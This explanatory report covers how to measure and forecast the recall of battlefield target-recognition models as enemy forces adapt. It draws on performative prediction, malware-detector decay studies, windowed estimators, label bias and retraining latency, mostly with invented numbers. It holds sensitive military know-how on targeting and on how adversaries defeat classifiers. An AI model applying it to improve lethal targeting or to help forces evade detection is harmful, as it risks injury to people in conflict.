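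To separate the season from the enemy, an evaluator can make a matched comparison. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that recall was 95% in winter and is 80% in spring, when a fifth of the enemy's vehicles have new armour. The evaluator sorts the spring pictures by whether the vehicle has changed, and compares vehicles of the same type, seen by the same sensor from a similar distance and angle:

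| | Winter | Spring |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged vehicles | 95% | 86% |
| Vehicles with new armour | none | 56% |
| All vehicles | 95% | 80% |

The model's score on unchanged vehicles fell by nine points because of the season. In spring, the model scores 30 points lower on vehicles with the new armour than on unchanged vehicles in similar scenes. A fifth of the vehicles have the new armour, so the enemy's change lowers the overall score by 0.2 × 30, or six points. Attributing the full 15-point drop to the enemy would make the effect of its change look 2.5 times as large as it is.

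The precision of these estimates depends on the number of pictures. With 200 spring pictures of unchanged vehicles and 50 of the new armour, the loss due to the season would be nine points, give or take five, and the loss due to the enemy's change would be six points, give or take three.

*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) provides a general method for finding comparable cases in old and new data. The method trains a classifier to tell the two apart, and gives most weight to examples that the classifier can't confidently assign to either. Performance on these shared cases shows whether the tested model has become worse at the same kind of example. The method attributes the rest of the drop to familiar but harder cases becoming more common, and to cases that were rare or absent before.

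This method would fail if applied directly to winter and spring pictures, because a classifier could tell them apart by the leaves and almost nothing would count as shared. But it also works on descriptions of the pictures. If the evaluator describes each picture by vehicle type, armour, distance and angle, an unchanged tank in January can again be compared with an unchanged tank in May.

An army could also park a captured tank in one place and film it from the same height every month. The enemy can't alter that tank, so any fall in recall must come from the season, the sensor or the surroundings. But this test would not show how enemy crews use the season. When the trees come into leaf, crews can park under them, and recall then falls because of both the foliage and the crews' decision to park there. If the evaluator records whether each vehicle is under trees or in the open, they can measure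 how much of the loss comes from more vehicles being under cover.

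## How does an enemy who reacts to the model differ from ordinary change over time?

In May, a crew might park under trees to hide from recognition software, a human drone pilot or the sun. The reason doesn't change how far the model's recall has already fallen, but it affects what happens after the next update. Retraining the model has no effect on the leaves, but an enemy who was hiding from the old model may also adapt to the new one.

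Barboza (2026), in *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective*, points out that most definitions of drift leave out its cause. Sethi and Kantardzic (2018), writing about computer security in *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data*, focus on the cause. They distinguish adversarial drift by three features: only the opponent's class of data changes, the change depends on the model in use, and the opponent is trying to make that model fail.

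### Few changes in Ukraine have all three marks

The data often changes for other classes as well as the enemy's. Both armies put cages on their tanks, so a model that distinguishes Russian tanks from Ukrainian ones has to classify unfamiliar examples of both. Ukraine's own decision to start hunting supply trucks far behind the front brought civilian traffic into the data.

An evaluator can judge whether a change depended on the model by asking what Russia would have done if Ukraine had used a different one. Russia would still have fitted cages and built jet-powered drones. The striped trucks are less clear, because Russia would have had little reason to paint them if it had faced only human pilots, but nothing public suggests that the painters knew which model they faced. Sethi and Kantardzic describe a closer dependence, in which the attacker submits trial samples to the classifier, sees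 which ones pass and builds the attack from those.

The stripes best fit the third mark, the aim of making the model fail. But Sethi and Kantardzic count a change only if it lowers the model's performance, and nobody has published evidence that the stripes do. The clearest case in the war may therefore fall outside their definition, and so may most of the changes that could have damaged a test result more.

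A change can also be partly a response to the model. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) calls drift "performative" if the model's own predictions cause it and "intrinsic" otherwise, and says both can occur at once. Ordinary drift detectors can't distinguish them. The paper proposes replacing some of the model's answers with an arbitrary pattern, reversing the pattern at intervals and checking whether the incoming data change with each reversal. This worked well in simulations. An army that tried it would have to give wrong answers about real targets long enough for the enemy to notice, which few commanders would accept.

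### When fielding a model changes the data

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) describes this feedback mathematically. In one of its examples, a bank scores loan applicants, who then rearrange their finances to get a better score. Let θ again be the model's internal numbers. The distribution map D(θ) gives the distribution of inputs and labels after people have responded to the model. In ordinary change over time, the distribution depends on the date but not on θ.

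Strategic classification is the special case in which people change their own inputs to get a better result. Someone who starts with input x chooses the new input x′ that maximises the benefit, u(x′, θ), minus the cost of changing, c(x′, x).

Here is a toy military version. All enemy trucks start with a paint darkness of x = 10, and the model is a single number θ, the darkness it expects. Suppose the danger to a truck is θx′ and repainting costs (x′ − x)²/(2ε), the same form of cost that Perdomo and colleagues use in a simulation of loan applicants. The enemy minimises the sum of the two. Setting its derivative, θ + (x′ − x)/ε, to zero gives

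x′ = x − εθ.

When paint is cheaper, ε is larger and the enemy responds more strongly. After each response, the army retrains by setting θ to the darkness of the trucks it now sees.

| Model version | ε = 0.5: model expects | Trucks become | Error in use | ε = 1: model expects | Trucks become | Error in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 5 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
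| 3 | 7.5 | 6.25 | 1.25 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 4 | 6.25 | 6.9 | 0.6 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Every version scores perfectly on the latest data available before fielding, because the army has just matched it to the trucks in that data. With ε = 0.5, the errors in use shrink and both sides settle at a darkness of about 6.7. Perdomo and colleagues call a model that has settled in this way performatively stable, meaning that retraining on the data it produces would return the same model. With ε = 1, the two sides keep swapping places and never settle.

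In the general theory, ε measures the sensitivity of the distribution map. A map is ε-sensitive if, for any two models θ and θ′,

W₁(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖.

W₁ is the earth mover's distance. If each distribution is a pile of sand, it is the smallest average distance the sand must travel to turn one pile into the other. So ε limits how far the data can move for a given change in the model.

Two more constants describe the loss function, which retraining minimises. The smoothness constant β limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes when the data or the model changes. The convexity constant γ is the least curvature of the loss as θ varies, so a large γ means the loss rises steeply in every direction from a single lowest point.

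If two models differ by a distance d, their data differ by at most εd. This changes the slope of the loss by at most βεd, which moves the minimum of a bowl-shaped loss with curvature γ by at most εβd/γ. Each retraining therefore multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. Retraining settles if ε < γ/β, because this factor is then below 1, but it can fail to settle otherwise. In the toy example, the loss is (x − θ)²/2, so β and γ both equal 1 and the limit is ε = 1.

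### An enemy who changes everything at once

An abrupt response can violate the condition even when the model barely changes. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which the outcome is always 1 if θ is below ½ and always 0 otherwise, so retraining alternates between 0 and 1 forever. Two almost identical models on either side of ½ produce completely different data, so no finite ε is large enough.

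Suppose an enemy commander decides whether to disguise a whole fleet of trucks, and the enemy loses half of the trucks that the model finds. The disguise would cut recall to 50%, but disguising 100 trucks would cost as much as losing 10. The enemy would then lose 25 disguised trucks per 100, and the disguise would bring the total to the equivalent of 35. Without the disguise, it would lose half the percentage that the model finds, so the disguise is worthwhile only if recall on plain trucks is above 70%. A model with 69% recall keeps that recall, but one with 71% soon faces a disguised fleet and drops to 50%, so the model with the better test score does worse in use.

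A real fleet would probably change more gradually, because disguise takes some units more effort than others, and units misjudge the threat and take different amounts of time to act. So an army that lets its crews choose their own disguise is more likely to meet the condition than one whose headquarters orders a single scheme.

The theorem doesn't cover most modern recognition models, because the loss of a neural network is generally not a single bowl and has no positive γ. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) offers a version in which the response depends on the model's predictions instead of its internal numbers. The basic theory also assumes that the next distribution depends only on the model. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes a "stateful" variant in which it also depends on the last distribution. This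 suits an army better, since an army starts from the trucks it has already painted. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no real-world dataset that records a distribution map, so nobody can look up ε for the Russian army. The condition is mainly useful for showing which features of an enemy make retraining unstable.

### How success can shorten the life of a test result

A score measured before fielding shows how the new model performs against an enemy who hasn't yet responded to it. If the army tests a new model θ₁ on data collected while an older model θ₀ was in use, it estimates the loss of θ₁ under D(θ₀), the data distribution when the enemy is responding to θ₀, but its troops will experience the loss of θ₁ under D(θ₁). Newer data would fix the problem if conditions were only changing over time, but here even pictures taken yesterday show vehicles that the enemy prepared for the old model.

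A successful model gives the enemy a reason to change. The enemy has little reason to react to one that performs badly or is rarely used, so that model's test result may stay accurate for a long time. 24 Канал's *Помогают украинским дронам* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, links the striped trucks to the road from Crimea through Mariupol, which Ukrainian drones had brought under fire. That fits the theory, but the Russians were responding to strikes, not to a recall figure. A cheaper drone or a better warhead could prompt the same response, and the model's test result would then go out of date because another part of the weapon had improved.

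The choice of model may also affect how well defenders can respond after an attacker evades it. Sethi, Kantardzic and colleagues (2018), in *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning*, argue that a classifier that accepts only a narrow range of inputs as harmless is harder to evade. But attackers who do evade it must look almost exactly like harmless users, which makes the attack harder to notice and leaves less information for retraining. A test of resistance to evasion would score the strict classifier higher but would not measure these later problems.

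### The longest record comes from malware

Malware detection has the best public data on classifiers that face opponents over many years. In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) collected 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious. They scored detectors by F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines recall with precision, the share of alarms that are correct. In the usual test, they shuffled all three years together, split the apps into ten parts and tested on each part after training on the other nine. In the realistic test, they trained on apps from 2014 and tested on those from each later month.

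| Detector | Shuffled test | Trained on 2014, tested on 2015–16 |
|---|---|---|
| DREBIN | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| MaMaDroid | 0.83 | 0.32 |

Malware comes in families of related programs. A shuffled test puts members of nearly every family into the training set, including families that did not exist in 2014. The detectors also ranked differently in the two tests. A deep-learning detector performed about as well as DREBIN in the shuffled test. In the realistic test, it did worse than DREBIN for the first few months but better over the full two years, averaging 0.64.

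In later studies, the drop in detector performance ranges from barely any to a collapse. The largest study, *McNdroid* (Kamol, Lopez and colleagues, 2026), covers 858,859 Android apps from 2013 to 2025. *Moirae* (2026) and *MARD* (2026) both tested CL-Malware, an Android detector designed to keep learning. *AsmRAG* (2026) followed a standard detector called EMBER over 19 months.

| Source | Measure | Early score | Late score |
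|---|---|---|---|
| Kamol and colleagues | F1, standard detectors trained on 2013 apps | About 0.9 (2014) | About 0.3 (2018–25) |
| *Moirae* | Accuracy of CL-Malware | 92% (2017) | 62% (2021) |
| *MARD* | F1 of CL-Malware | About 0.90 (2017–19) | 0.71 (2021) |
| *AsmRAG* | F1 of EMBER | 0.95 (mid-2023) | 0.91 (second half of 2024) |

*MARD* puts CL-Malware's accuracy in 2021 at 71%, about ten points above the figure in *Moirae*. The choice of apps and the way researchers run the detector evidently affect the results a great deal. The choice of years does too, an effect that Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) call "temporal luck" in *Beyond the TESSERACT*. On one dataset, the detector MalScan averaged an F1 of 0.42 when trained on 2015 and tested on 2016, but 0.83 when trained on 2017 and tested on 2018. Results vary too much to infer a fixed rate of decay from any one of these studies.

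The overall score can also stay flat while the system gets worse in use. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) trained a detector on the first three months of a 14-month collection. The detector's ability to rank malicious programs above harmless ones stayed almost perfect throughout, but a threshold set to give false alarms on 0.1% of harmless programs gave them on 0.62% in one later month. Malware families absent from training grew from 1.3% to 18% of a month's malware, and the detector caught 70–96% of the programs in them, compared with 97–99% for familiar families. As in the tank-variant example, the overall detection rate is an average weighted by how common each group is, but here the data are real.

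In the last two months of that study, monthly retraining raised recall from 96.2% to 99.5%. It worked less well over a longer period. Kamol and colleagues retrained one detector every month with up to 400 newly labelled apps, and its F1 still fell from 0.96 in 2014 to 0.71 for 2018–25.

Two systems that use language models to reason about what an app does have held up better without retraining. *Moirae*'s accuracy stayed between about 87% and 92% from 2017 to 2021, although its recall fell to about 77% in 2021. *MARD*'s F1 stayed above 0.84. However, the language models' training data may have included descriptions of the 2021 malware, in which case the tests don't show how the systems would handle malware that nobody has yet described.

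### How far the comparison holds

Malware authors can often try their programs on a detector before releasing them, and can copy a successful version with almost no effort. An army has to paint each truck and usually learns how well the paint works only when someone attacks. These differences should make malware change faster than vehicles.

Researchers also have far more data on malware. Pendlebury and colleagues drew their sample from a public collection of more than 8.5 million apps with dates and antivirus results. Even with that much data, they stopped at 2016, partly because antivirus verdicts take about a year to settle. An evaluator at the front would have a few pictures of a new disguise and no archive to draw on.

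The malware figures don't isolate adversarial drift either. Kamol and colleagues found that harmless apps had moved further from their 2013 form than malicious ones, especially in their internal structure. They suggest that changes in Android and in programming practice are the reason. The TESSERACT result is good evidence that shuffled tests overstate performance when new kinds of target keep appearing, but it can't show how much a tank detector's performance would decline, or how much of that decline the enemy would cause.

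### What holds the enemy back

Adapting takes effort. Russian ground crews had to take the tyres off their bombers before every flight, and infantry that avoids vehicles has to walk. *Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback* (2022) notes that ε, the sensitivity of the data to the deployed model, grows when people can manipulate their features more easily, so retraining should be more likely to settle when features are hard to change.

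An out-of-date test result is not always bad news, because adapting can also hurt the enemy. If a model's success forces the enemy to abandon trucks and carry ammunition on foot, the model's recall may collapse while the enemy's supplies shrink. The army then needs new evidence about the model, but recall doesn't measure the model's effect on those supplies.

The enemy also sees little of the model. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that people rarely know a model's internal numbers and usually respond to its decisions. In war even the decisions are mostly hidden. A truck may get through because the software missed it, because the operator looked away or because no drone was nearby. Suppose drones hit plain trucks on 20% of trips and trucks disguised with stripes on 15%. The enemy would need records of about 460 trips by each kind before the five-point difference exceeded its margin of error,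 so it could easily keep a useless disguise or drop a good one. However, Russia takes captured drones apart, and one with a working model on board could reveal far more than the record of strikes.

A disguise as distinctive as the stripes can backfire once a model has learned to recognise it, but only while the enemy keeps using it.

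## How can performance today be estimated from dated tests?

An evaluator who wants to know a model's recall this week has only test results from earlier weeks. Those results can still support a useful estimate if the evaluator knows how old each one is.

### Keeping the dates

Suppose an army has labelled drone video from January to July. If it splits the video at random, July's vehicles end up in both the training and the test set, as in the shuffled malware tests. The score can look strong even while the model fails on later data, as *Drift Happens* (2026) warns. The alternative is to train on everything up to a cut-off date and test on each month separately. *Drift Happens* arranges the scores in a grid, which might look like this, with invented recalls:

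| Trained on data up to | April test | May test | June test | July test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | 94% | 90% | 85% | 79% |
| May | 94% | 93% | 89% | 84% |
| June | 93% | 93% | 94% | 89% |

The usual test uses held-out pictures from the last month of training, so its scores (94%, 93% and 94%) don't show how performance changes afterwards. By the end of June, the evaluator can see that the April and May models each lost four points in their first month, so a sensible forecast for the June model in July is about 90%.

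How quickly such scores fall depends heavily on the subject. Iovine and colleagues found that a model tested on satellite images of land use kept at least 60% of a newer model's accuracy for an average of about five years. That threshold is lenient, and no one was trying to disguise the airports and hospitals in the images.

Each video's date has to be the day the camera recorded the scene, because it may be labelled or uploaded months later. Adding dates afterwards is tedious and sometimes impossible. For a study of dated test scores, Thomas and colleagues had to regroup a public database of software flaws by publication date, because its yearly files follow the year in each flaw's ID number. They also left a set of questions about company accounts out of their monthly analysis because the set gave only the year.

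### How many weeks to average

The evaluator has to decide how many weeks of test results to use. Using more weeks provides more labels and reduces random error, but the older labels reflect enemy behavior that has since changed.

In the running example, a new vehicle variant lowers recall by three percentage points a week. Suppose the evaluators label 100 targets each week and recall is near 90%. The variance of one week's score is 0.9 × 0.1/100 = 0.0009, which is a standard deviation of three points, or nine squared points. Averaging k weeks divides this variance by k. But the average age of the data is then (k − 1)/2 weeks, so the estimate is too high by 3(k − 1)/2 points. The expected squared error is

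9/k + (3(k − 1)/2)².

| Weeks averaged | From sampling | From outdated data | Total (squared points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 2.25 | 6.75 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 12 |
| 4 | 2.25 | 20.25 | 22.5 |

Using the latest two weeks of results gives the smallest typical error, 2.6 points, compared with 3 points for the latest week alone and 4.7 for four weeks. If recall fell by only one point a week, three weeks would be best. If the evaluators had 400 labels a week instead of 100, the latest week alone would be best.

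The army cares more about next week's recall than this week's, and by next week recall will have fallen another three points. The latest score alone forecasts next week's recall better than any average that includes earlier weeks, with a squared error of 18. Extending a straight line through the last four weeks by one week reduces the squared error to 13.5, but only if the fall continues. If the enemy has finished converting its vehicles and recall levels off, the line's squared error is 22.5, compared with 9 for repeating the latest score.

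### What the older theory assumed

Mathematicians have studied this trade-off since the early 1990s. *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (Mazzetto and Upfal, 2023) describes the standard setting, in which the distribution changes by at most Δ with each new example. Averaging the last k examples gives a sampling error of about 1/√k and an error from outdated data of up to about kΔ. The total is smallest when k is proportional to Δ^(−2/3), which makes the error proportional to Δ^(1/3). So if an enemy changes eight times as fast, the best number of examples to average falls to a quarter and the best achievable error doubles.

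To use this result, the evaluator needs to know Δ in advance, which in war would mean knowing the most the enemy could change in a week. Mazzetto and Upfal say this requirement is often unrealistic, and their method doesn't need it. It compares the newest r examples with the newest 2r and keeps doubling the window until the two sets differ by more than chance would explain.

*Learning with a Drifting Target Concept* (Hanneke, Kanade and Yang, 2015) also uses the data to choose the window, but for a different kind of change. In its theory, the inputs always come from the same distribution, and only the rule for labelling them changes. The theory therefore covers captured vehicles changing sides, which is concept drift, but not tanks being hidden under nets. It also assumes that the sequence of rules doesn't depend on the data, which excludes an enemy who reacts to what the model gets right.

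### Letting the data choose the window

*Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Han, Huang and Wang, 2024) presents the most direct method for an evaluator. The method estimates a fixed model's current error without assuming anything about how fast the data change, and it can be applied to recall.

1. For every window of the last k weeks, calculate the average recall m_k over all n_k labels in the window.
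2. Calculate a noise allowance a_k = s_k√(2 ln(2/δ)/n_k), where s_k is the standard deviation of the individual results (1 for a found target, 0 for a missed one). The parameter δ sets how cautious the method is. With δ = 0.1, the value in the paper's experiments, a_k is about 2.4 standard errors.
3. Compare the window with every shorter window i. If m_k and m_i differ by more than a_k + a_i, noise probably can't explain the difference, so the older weeks must come from a different situation. The largest such excess is the gap g_k, which is zero if no difference exceeds the allowances.
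4. Choose the window with the smallest sum a_k + g_k, and report its average.

Suppose recall was 95% for months, and this week the enemy gives its whole fleet the new variant, so that recall drops to 50%. With 100 labels a week, and assuming that each measured score happens to equal the true one, the method gives:

| Weeks in window | Average recall | Noise allowance | Gap | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
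| 1 | 50% | 12.3 | 0 | 12.3 |
| 2 | 72.5% | 7.7 | 2.5 | 10.2 |
| 3 | 80% | 5.7 | 12.0 | 17.7 |

The method correctly rejects the long windows but chooses a two-week window and estimates performance at 72.5%, when the true figure is 50%. A week later, its estimate would still be 65%. The drop would have been obvious immediately from the weekly scores.

The method does even worse with the slow fall. Two weeks after the variant appears, recall is 89%, just below the army's requirement of 90%. None of the differences between windows exceeds the allowances, so the method uses all the data it has. With 20 weeks of data, it would report about 94.5%, and the army would think the model still passed.

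These results are consistent with the theorem. Han and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the error is within a constant and a logarithmic factor of the best any window could achieve, and with 100 labels those factors matter a great deal. The full formula has another term, which they set to zero in their experiments and which would add about eight points to the allowance for a single week.

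Those experiments tested a slightly different task, choosing between models, and the method did well. For estimating the share of machine-learning papers that concern deep learning, the best of five fixed windows was 64 weeks. For apartment prices in Dubai, which moved abruptly, it was four months. The adaptive method came close to the best fixed window on the prices. On the papers it was somewhat worse than the best window but easily beat the one-week window. This is useful to an evaluator who doesn't know which window suits their situation. The method also assumes independent examples, so 100 labeled frames of the same tank don't count as 100 labels.

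*Adaptive Estimation and Learning under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Baby, Tang and colleagues, 2025) presents an estimator that uses no window. It rewrites the series of scores using wavelets. In the simplest version, this gives an overall average and a set of differences, such as the last two weeks compared with the two before, and the last week compared with the one before that. The estimator sets the differences that could be noise to zero, shrinks the others, and adds everything back together to estimate the current score. Smoother wavelets can also follow a trend, which no average can.

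On a smooth, wavy signal with little noise, the smoother wavelets had a mean squared error of 0.02, compared with 0.38 for the method of Han and colleagues. On a signal that jumped at random between 0 and 1, the errors were 0.19 and 0.20, little better than the 0.25 from always answering one half. The wavelets' error on the jumping signal fell to 0.07 when the researchers supplied the exact noise level, which an evaluator can roughly estimate from the number of labels.

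On the Dubai prices, the simplest wavelets did better than the adaptive window when only 1% of the data was available for checking models, and slightly worse with 5%. This suggests that wavelets have an advantage when labels are scarce, but 100 labels a week may still be too few. With four weeks of data from the running example, the recommended threshold would remove every difference and leave the plain four-week average, which is 4.5 points too high.

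### Do old scores predict new ones?

Thomas and colleagues made the largest direct measurement of how test results lose value with age. They scored 13 open language models, six of them in two modes (19 versions in total), on 12 dated datasets, with tasks such as classifying patents, matching legal citations and rating the severity of software flaws. For each past date, they forecast the next score using only the earlier ones, then compared the forecast with the actual score.

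Forecasts were worse when they relied on older scores, both for scores one to eight years old and for scores one to 48 months old. Accuracy declined smoothly, with no particular age at which a score stopped being useful. Large errors grew fastest. The next table gives the average error of several forecasting methods, in percentage points.

| Forecast of the next score | Yearly data | Monthly data |
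|---|---|---|
| Average of all earlier scores | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| Straight-line trend | 2.8 | 1.5 |
| Most recent score | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| Exponential smoothing | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| Chronos-2, a general forecasting model | 1.9 | 1.3 |

The most recent score was a better estimate than the average of all earlier ones, by about a third on yearly data and a fifth on monthly data. A single month's score is noisier than a year's, so including some older scores helped on monthly data, for example through exponential smoothing, which gives scores less weight as they age. The choice between one week and two involves the same trade-off.

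Pooling old scores can also lead evaluators to choose the wrong model. In one task, sorting scientific papers by subject from their titles, the same Llama model had the best historical average in all 11 years tested, although a Qwen model performed better in 10 of them.

These are language tasks without an enemy, and most of the datasets had thousands of examples a year. Thomas and colleagues found the same pattern in one test that combined images with text, on Reddit posts, and a much steeper one in programming problems, where the average error rose from 8 points for month-old scores to 19 for year-old ones. Recent scores probably predict best for target recognition too, since this requires only that the data change gradually. But we can't infer from an error of two points a year how large the errors would be in Ukraine.

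### Sudden changes

Every method so far learns from the past, so none can foresee an unprecedented change. In *Temporal Generalization*, Madaan, Chopra and Cho (2025) tried to predict the future model itself from how its internal numbers had changed in earlier updates. On tasks from news summaries to satellite images, no method consistently beat using the latest model. They explain that without strong assumptions about how the data change, the future "can be arbitrarily different".

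Russia's jet-powered drones show why it is hard to estimate current performance from old tests. A forecast based on the model's steady scores over the two years when these drones were rare would have been accurate until the month they became common. An evaluator could have done better by measuring the model's recall on the few jet drones already seen and using it to calculate what overall recall would be if they became common, although that requires someone to have labelled enough of them.

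### Plenty of footage, few labels

Ukraine has plenty of drone footage. Zavadska (2026), in *Ukraine War Videos Become Training Ground for Military AI*, reports that a training dataset available to NATO and Ukrainian users had gained more than 500,000 hours of it. But most of this footage can't be used as a test until someone has marked the targets in it, and measuring this week's recall requires footage recorded this week.

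*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to estimate a model's current error rate with few human labels. A second model labels a large set of pictures, and people label a small set to correct the resulting estimate. For example, the army's model might get 12% of 10,000 pictures wrong according to the second model's labels. On 100 other pictures, its error rate is 11% by the second model's labels but 15% by people's. The second model's labels therefore understate the error by four points, and the corrected estimate is 16%. The corrected estimate is right on average however bad the second model is, though a bad one saves few human labels. Both sets must be random samples of the current data.

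Zhang and colleagues use these estimates to trigger an alarm with a guaranteed limit on false alarms. The alarm goes off when the average error since fielding exceeds the original error by a set tolerance, so a long period of low error delays it. If a model's error stays at 10% for ten weeks and then jumps to 30%, the average exceeds a five-point tolerance only in the fourth week at 30%, even if every weekly estimate is exact. After 30 weeks at 10%, the alarm would go off only in the eleventh.

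### Footage of the targets that someone found

The labels may be biased, because people usually label the targets that they or the software noticed. If nobody noticed a tank hidden in a wood, the wood looks empty in hours of video that few analysts have time to search.

Suppose the model finds 70% of the enemy's vehicles and human operators find a third of those it misses. Out of 1,000 vehicles, the model finds 700 and the operators find another 100. A test on these 800 gives a recall of 700/800, or 87.5%, although the true figure is 70%. The enemy then introduces a better disguise that works on the operators too. The model finds 500 vehicles, and the operators find only a tenth of the rest, or 50. Measured recall rises to 500/550, or 91%, although true recall has fallen by 20 points to 50%.

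Nobody seems to have published a measurement of this bias in combat footage, but medical researchers have long studied the same problem. Doctors give the definitive test for a disease mainly to patients who already look ill, and *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces the study of the resulting "verification bias" back to 1983. In simulations of medical models, *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (2022) found that scores can be too high when easier cases are more likely to have labels.

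Ukraine's Defence Ministry has said that AI systems analyse more than 100,000 drone video feeds a month and help to identify about 70% of enemy targets in real time (Antoniuk, 2026, *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI*). If the total includes only targets that someone eventually found, the 70% is not the share of all enemy targets in the field that AI helped to identify.

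Giving more weight to under-represented cases can correct the bias if the evaluator knows which factors, such as distance or cover, made a target likely to get a label. It can't help with a kind of target that never gets a label. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that an algorithm can learn nothing about such a group without further assumptions.

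A more reliable method is to pick stretches of video at random and have analysts search them thoroughly, whether or not anyone reported a target. If a target appears once in 20 hours of video on average, collecting 100 a week takes 2,000 hours of viewing, a full working week for 50 people. This method also measures recall only on targets that a patient human can find in the video.

### Alarms that need no labels

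Because labels are slow to collect, many developers monitor the inputs instead and raise an alarm when the inputs stop looking like the test data. The alarm can go off within hours of the first striped truck appearing, provided enough striped trucks appear to stand out. It shows that the test no longer covers what the cameras record.

A shift in the input data doesn't show that the model has become worse. The first snow changes every picture but may not affect recall, and *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) criticises earlier methods for giving false alarms on harmless shifts like this. Crews will soon ignore an alarm that goes off with every change in the weather.

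Finding no change in the inputs is also weak evidence that performance has held up. If the correct labels change but the inputs don't, any calculation on the inputs gives the same result as before and so can't reveal the change. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026), which concerns financial and similar decisions, calls this a mathematical limit rather than an engineering shortcoming. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) adds that an opponent can exploit this limit by changing behaviour in ways that leave the inputs the same. For example, if decoys looked exactly like strike drones, Russia could change the proportion of decoys without changing the inputs, as long as the total number of drones stayed the same.

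Alarms can also miss harm that is detectable in principle. In a simulation with 22 input features, *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) made a model's precision fall from 0.78 to below 0.70. None of several standard input monitors gave a reliable signal. One raised occasional alarms before anything had changed, because it was checking so many features. A monitor that used true labels detected the fall soon after it began, but when labels arrived a week late, its alarm came several steps later.

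Some methods go further and estimate the current score from unlabelled data. A common one reweights old labelled examples until they resemble the new inputs. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that such methods usually assume that the correct label for any given input hasn't changed. They also need relevant old examples to reweight. If caged tanks go from 10% to 40% of the total, the evaluator can count each old picture of a caged tank four times as heavily, but this doesn't work if the old data contain no caged tanks.

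An alarm is therefore most useful for deciding which footage people should look at first. The evaluator then has to keep that footage separate from the random sample, because the alarm picked it for being unusual. Recall calculated from the two combined would represent neither the new vehicles nor the enemy's whole force.

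## Can retraining keep pace, and does the new model count as tested?

When analysts find that a model misses the enemy's new vehicles, they can retrain it on pictures of those vehicles. Update latency is the time from the first sight of an enemy change to a retrained and tested model in use. If the enemy changes something else during that time, the new model is out of date when it arrives.

### Where the time goes

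Someone first has to notice that the enemy has adapted. People then collect and label examples of the change, retrain the model, test and approve the new version, and load it onto devices in the field. No army seems to have published how long each step takes for a single recognition model, so the available figures come from different systems.

The US Navy's Project AMMO retrains the models that underwater drones use to recognise mines and other targets. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) is the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology. Its page *Arize Ai — AMMO* lists the steps that the project's software has to support, including getting data off the vehicle and compiling the model for the vehicle's chip. Defense Daily's *Navy, DIU Tout Fast-Paced Retraining Of Automatic Target Recognition For UUVs* reports that in an exercise in fall 2023, the project cut the time for an update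 by 97%, from six months to "a few days" (a 97% cut would leave five or six). Verdict repeats the figure from a DIU blog post.

Defense and Munitions gives slower figures for the same project, with two weeks to retrain a model and two weeks to deploy it, or four weeks in total if the steps happen one after the other. The two accounts may use different start and end points, and DIU had an obvious reason to quote the shortest interval. Even four weeks is much faster than the old process. The work continued with a $16.5 million award, according to Axios' *Domino snags $16.5 million AI deal amid Pentagon software push* (2025). Stone (2026) reports in *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino for options* that the Navy later turned to the same contractor to deal with Iranian mines, again because it promised speed.

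The best Ukrainian figure comes from Zvook, whose developers need about a week to record a new weapon's sound. CSIS adds that they then update the software on all the microphone stations remotely. The week doesn't include training and testing, which take additional time.

Labelling may take longer than either. A developer for Ukraine's National Guard, who goes by "Walrus", told Euromaidan Press that labelling and cleaning data, along with training, is always the most expensive and time-consuming part of building a good model (*9,000 drones, terabytes a day*).

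| Step | Reported time | System | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing the change | A day at best, typically days to months | US libraries of radar signals | Vedula and colleagues |
| Collecting examples | About a week | Ukrainian microphones | CSIS |
| Labelling | No figure | Ukrainian drone video | Euromaidan Press |
| Retraining | 2 weeks (before the project, 12 months) | US underwater drones | Defense and Munitions |
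| Testing | Hours for a data file, months to nearly 2 years for flight software | US aircraft | Vedula and colleagues |
| Approval | No figure for a recognition model | – | – |
| Delivery | 2 weeks (before the project, 6 months) | US underwater drones | Defense and Munitions |

How long it takes to collect examples depends on how common the change is. In the earlier invented example, the model falls below its required 90% recall 12 days after a new variant appears. If the army's drones fly over 1,000 targets a week, about 90 of the targets they have flown over by then are the new variant, and the model has missed half of those. Humphreys estimated that the striped trucks would require thousands of images. Each truck can supply many video frames, but frames of the same truck are very similar. The model may therefore fail its requirement well before the army has enough data to fix it.

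Ukrainian developers save training time by retraining publicly available models on frontline data instead of building a network from scratch, Breaking Defense reports. CSIS found that they also prefer small models, which learn from small datasets, run on cheap chips and are quick to retrain. The Defence Ministry's Avengers team, which develops software for analysing drone video, found that several small models, each made for one kind of footage, were much more accurate than one large model.

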